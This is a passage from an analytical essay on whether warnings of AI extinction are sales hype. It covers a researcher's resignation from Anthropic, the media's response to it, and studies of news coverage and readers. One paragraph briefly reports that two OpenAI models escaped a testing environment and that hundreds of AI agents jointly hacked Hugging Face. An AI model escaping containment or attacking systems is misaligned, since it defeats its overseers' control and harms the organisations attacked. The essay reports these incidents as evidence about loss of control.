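Critics can drop the accusation of bad faith and still keep much of the claim. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour accepts that the insiders who give these warnings believe them. He calls the result "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. The danger becomes a reason to build the technology, because if conscientious people don't, worse people will. Marcus goes further, saying that whenever doomers warn that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more".

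Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement came out, in the largest stock market launch on record. The warnings had not frightened investors away. But investors had plenty of other reasons to want shares in a leading AI company, and Marcus offers no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products.

The claim that extinction warnings are advertising fits best when a company warns about its own product. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of describing self-improving AI as a danger to the public and as an advantage to investors. In September, when a departing researcher accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson replied that AI would bring "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest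 safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may all be true, but it is also a sales pitch, so a reporter should treat it more warily than a warning from Soares.

### Hacking ability and the end of the world

The critics also say that frightening claims overstate what AI can do. Anthropic's Mythos models are a good test of that charge. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, saying the model was far better than earlier ones at hacking software. That month Bender dismissed the industry's alarms as "unsubstantiated". In June the computer scientist Cal Newport said on PBS that Mythos was not a revolutionary jump over earlier models.

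The evidence since then mostly supports Anthropic on this point. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public record in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

In July Anthropic reported a more striking result in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers should not be able to forge. HAWK had not been deployed, but it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find. Although Anthropic had a commercial reason to announce the result,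 HAWK's designers had no such reason to accept it, and they withdrew HAWK the next day. "Unsubstantiated" no longer fits what Anthropic said about hacking, though it was a reasonable word in April, when few outsiders could examine the model.

None of this establishes that AI could wipe out humanity. The ability to break a signature scheme doesn't give a program goals of its own, and extinction would require several further steps. Suppose that AI capable enough to be dangerous is certain to arrive, that it has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping human control, and that an escaped system has a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 1 in 100. The HAWK attack is evidence about capability, but it is little evidence about the other two probabilities. Marcus thinks the argument fails at the last step. He has never seen a doomer explain convincingly how even a hostile superintelligence,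 a machine far more capable than any human, would kill every last person. But a risk of 1 in 100 would still be 100,000 times Price's limit.

Some incidents in 2026 are better evidence about whether people can control AI. Two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, and hundreds of AI agents worked together to hack the company Hugging Face. These incidents are reasons to take loss of control seriously, though they are far less serious than extinction.

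Sceptics can also conflate the two subjects. The photo caption on Jennifer O'Connell's column describes technology companies' call to adopt quantum-resistant cryptography as "this week's doomsday klaxon". Replacing vulnerable codes is ordinary maintenance, and people can recommend it without believing in doomsday.

### Jacob Coxon on the news

The accusation Anthropic was answering in September came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had been at the company for only a few months after working at OpenAI. He announced his resignation on X on 8 September, after giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive. He wrote that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" AI could wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent and said the company did not yet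 have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024.

Television and radio covered the story the next day. Good Morning America's *Insiders' new AI warning* (2026) lasted 91 seconds and paired Coxon with OpenAI's chief scientist, who was also urging caution. Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he was most scared of AI being "used to make itself more intelligent", according to a post from the programme that The Daily Wire (2026) quoted. The host of a KLCC (2026) radio segment called the prediction "jaw-dropping" and said it was hard to know how seriously to take it. When she asked how it could come true, the reporter turned to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough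 to kill* (2026) quoted Coxon comparing AI development to "Terminator".

The fullest of these items was a seven-minute interview with a Wall Street Journal reporter, Amrith Ramkumar, in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The presenter, Geoff Bennett, explained that the fear was about a chain of events involving much more capable systems, not a murderous chatbot. He also raised the suspicion that people in the industry give these warnings out of self-interest. Ramkumar answered that Coxon had left the industry and so did not necessarily have anything to gain. Coxon made the same point to Axios, saying he had quit two months before any of his equity would have vested (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)).

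Bender would still object to much of this coverage. The only sceptic Ramkumar named was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, and neither man mentioned wrongful arrests or exploited workers. A month earlier, CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2026) had covered Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disputing the "doom" outlook. A viewer who saw both CNN programmes heard from a doomer and a booster, the pairing Bender calls misleading.

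Marcus objected to the CNN interview for a different reason, complaining that the media too rarely separate what Coxon was in a position to know from speculation. He still defended Coxon against attacks on his character and valued his account of what people inside the companies think. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he could testify that many people there fear extinction, and Hubinger confirmed it. Their fear is news even if they are wrong. But having worked at Anthropic does not settle whether AI could kill everyone by 2030, which is a forecast.

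Other journalists were sceptical too. A reporter at Fortune (2026) wanted more information and "receipts". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* pointed out that Coxon had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. In the Irish Times, Mark O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026) linked apocalyptic ideas to the industry's desire for investment. Three days later, the same paper ran a column about the coverage itself. Linehan's *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026) found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

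The 100 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right or that he was wrong. Lichtenberg thinks public anger about data centres had prepared people to listen, and adds that a belief can also spread because people keep hearing it, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. True warnings can spread that way as easily as false ones.

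## What studies of news coverage and readers have found

Researchers have counted articles to measure how often ordinary news about AI mentions extinction. Most of these counts end in 2024, so they are better evidence about the years when the critics first complained than about the present.

### How many articles mention extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, listed the actual and possible harms in each article and sorted them into categories, so one article could fall into several. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles.

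| Risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% | 4,130 |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 2,120 |
| Existential risks | 7.24% | 1,180 |
| Environmental harm | 1.86% | 300 |

These numbers are evidence against the idea that extinction dominates news about AI's dangers. Discrimination came up in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk, and economic harm in more than three times as many. Fewer than 3 percent of all the AI articles in the collection, including those that mentioned no harm, raised existential risk.

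Extinction came up in about four times as many articles as the damage from AI's use of energy, water and minerals. This supports the critics' case, since Bender and Hanna recommend the opposite priority. Discrimination came up in twice as many articles as extinction, but a critic who judges coverage by the harm AI has already done could say that extinction still got too much.

Allaham and colleagues left concentration of power, one of the three harms in the DAIR statement, out of the table because GPT-4o recognised only 27 percent of the examples that human coders had found. In a sample of 1,060 statements that two of the researchers labelled by hand, existential risk came up 38 times, discrimination 37 times and concentrated power 22 times. The sample is small and counts statements instead of articles, but it suggests that the gap between existential risk and discrimination may be narrower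 than it appears in the table.

The researchers also checked GPT-4o's labels against the hand-labelled sample. They calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of real cases it found. A perfect score is 1, and GPT-4o averaged only 0.60 across all categories. It scored 0.84 on existential risk, even though the instructions printed in the paper define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying error. The model seems to have relied on the category's name instead. It found 95 percent of the real cases, but a quarter of the statements it put in that category belonged elsewhere, so it probably missed few extinction warnings and, if anything, counted too many.

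The study by Allaham and colleagues has other limits that better labels would not fix. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls and missing pages, so subscription newspapers are scarce in the sample. They also gave a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story, and may have counted articles that quoted a warning in order to mock it.

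### Different dangers on the left and right

Right-leaning outlets raised existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harm, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning ones. In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), sorted 12,385 articles from six countries by a different list of risks. On AI safety and system failures, left-leaning American outlets tended to write about unreliable systems, such as chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about machines that could escape control or destroy humankind.

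Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets also meant different things by discrimination, which appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from the former and 24.9 percent of those from the latter. Examples from right-leaning outlets included Google's Gemini portraying the American founders as people of colour, and chatbots that favour leftists. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and about the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, a case that Bender and Hanna also use. A high count for discrimination therefore doesn't mean that the press is covering the kind the critics have in mind.

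### How the tone changed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared AI coverage on 18 popular free news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Language about warnings roughly tripled as a share of that coverage. In samples of sentences about danger, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the release and about two thirds afterwards.

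Much of the increase in sentences about danger came from practical worries such as fraud and cheating in school exams, and extinction was not the main reason for it. The share about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to nearly a third. Those threats are closer to what the critics object to, since readers cannot check a warning without details of who would be harmed or how. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement came out, so they miss almost all the coverage of it.

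Ryazanov and colleagues also tested something like Bender and Inie's complaint about language. The number of sentences describing AI as thinking or speaking rose from 190 to 1,011 because there was much more AI news, but their share of all sentences about AI fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent.

North American news is more cautious about AI than news elsewhere, but it is also more negative about most subjects. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared articles published up to September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 41 percent of the region's articles on other subjects. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the difference fell to 5 points after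 Piper and Pearman adjusted for the region's more negative coverage overall. The words that distinguished North American AI stories included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which are also themes of the critics.

Few counts of news coverage extend to 2025. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both AI terms and risk terms. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31 percent in 2016 to 7.70 percent in 2025. Shen used software to identify recurring topics and matched them to seven kinds of risk. Neither discrimination nor AI safety failures, the category that would include extinction, received any weight.

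Neither subject stood out as a theme of its own by this method, but the Journal didn't necessarily ignore them. Shen quotes one of its headlines about a "Godfather of AI" who still worries about human extinction. The method is also crude, since Shen's "misinformation" measure peaked mostly when the paper was covering AI laws and policy. Still, the result would probably have been different if the Journal had made extinction its main AI story.

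Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures. This is further evidence against the idea that extinction takes up most AI coverage.

### Whom reporters listen to

The critics have stronger evidence for their claims about sources. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, the institute's director, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, concluded from the research that Gebru is "largely right". He wrote that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI's present and future abilities at face value. He also complained of "plenty of sensationalist coverage" about killer robots and existential risks, though he praised some reporters.

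Ryazanov and colleagues describe earlier research on three decades of British and American news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. Only 6 percent of the experts were women, and journalists favoured experts from industry over academics. CARMA, a media monitoring company, found that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage. The public trusted academics most, and chief executives were among the least trusted sources.

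The press can rely on industry sources without amplifying extinction warnings. CARMA found that chief executives generated the most positive coverage, and Vicsek and colleagues found that the tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. Both findings fit Gebru's 2022 complaint about admiring articles better than the later complaint about frightening ones.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, a study of The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo between 2020 and 2023, gives some support to Bender's point that doomers and boosters share a belief in AI's inevitability. It found reporting more critical than the usual accusation of hype suggests, but also a recurring idea of "open-ended technological inevitability". A newspaper can therefore be sceptical of a company's promises and still write as though nobody could decide against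 the technology.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim that extinction warnings distract readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

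Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated several possible effects of AI. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The extinction headlines changed the average ratings as follows:

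| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. In Study 1 the headlines also raised the rating for immediate harm, the opposite of what distraction would do. Only those three effects remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of hypotheses they were testing.

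The −0.42 in Study 2 is the only result in the table that looks like distraction. After the correction its P value, the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Such a narrow miss is not enough to dismiss the result, but Study 3 gives a stronger reason to doubt it. That study had more participants, asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one of each kind, and found a small change in the other direction. However, half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so the effect may differ between the countries. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker result than their title suggests.

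The experiments also leave out much of what worries the critics. Hoes and Gilardi asked all participants directly about immediate harms, which reminded them of those harms. News coverage can influence which issues people think about unprompted, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also very different from following months of coverage. Survey respondents can rate both dangers highly, whereas editors, foundations and legislatures have to divide limited space, money and time between them. The experiments did not study how they make those decisions.

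Longer exposure can have a larger effect, at least on people who choose it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered the survey both before and after, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. Newcomers' estimates changed most, and none of the self-described experts raised theirs. The survey asked only about this risk and its priority, so it did not measure whether anyone became less concerned about present harms.

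### Concern without much interest

When Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Coxon resigned that month, but a single poll cannot show whether the coverage made people more worried.

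Existential risk does much worse when people compare it with other concerns about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, although adults under 25 ranked it fourth.

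Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction from AI seriously and want the public to demand regulation, so they have no obvious reason to play down the appeal of extinction warnings. They report that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" even after the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when stories about suicides linked to chatbots were in the news. If extinction warnings and present harms compete for the public's attention, the warnings don't seem to attract more of it.

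### Money, laws and votes

The distraction claim is more plausible for institutions. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between AI's real consequences and speculative risks. They argue that English-language news amplified warnings of catastrophe throughout 2023, and that these warnings shaped the British government's AI Safety Summit and talks among the G7 countries. They reviewed 167 papers and identified 14 kinds of risk and harm, which is good evidence that researchers had plenty of problems to report. But they did not count news coverage, so they argue that the gap exists without measuring it.

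The November 2023 summit partly supports their claim. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced a few days earlier, did address discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses.

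Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Google searches for Gebru, Bender and other critics mostly held steady or rose after the extinction warnings of spring 2023. These are only rough signs from one year. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, and nobody can know how much the critics would have received if the warnings had never made the news.

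Research has changed more than news coverage. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva also notes that most leading developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, but not for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

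This is the best evidence that present harms have become a lower priority somewhere, but it is weak evidence against the press, because conference reviewers and AI companies don't take their priorities from newspapers alone. Silva's definition of safety also includes ordinary work on securing models and understanding how they operate, so not all of the growth is in research on extinction.

Voters gave present harms plenty of attention in November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's post. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict data centre construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Environmental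 harm had been the least common subject in Allaham and colleagues' table, so its share of the news up to 2024 was a poor guide to what voters cared about two years later.

The extinction warnings did not stop people from voting on data centres, a problem close to home. But those votes are little evidence that people harmed by a false facial recognition match get enough attention. A higher electricity bill affects every household on the grid, while a false match may ruin one person's life without the neighbours hearing of it, so that person depends much more on reporters to make the case known.
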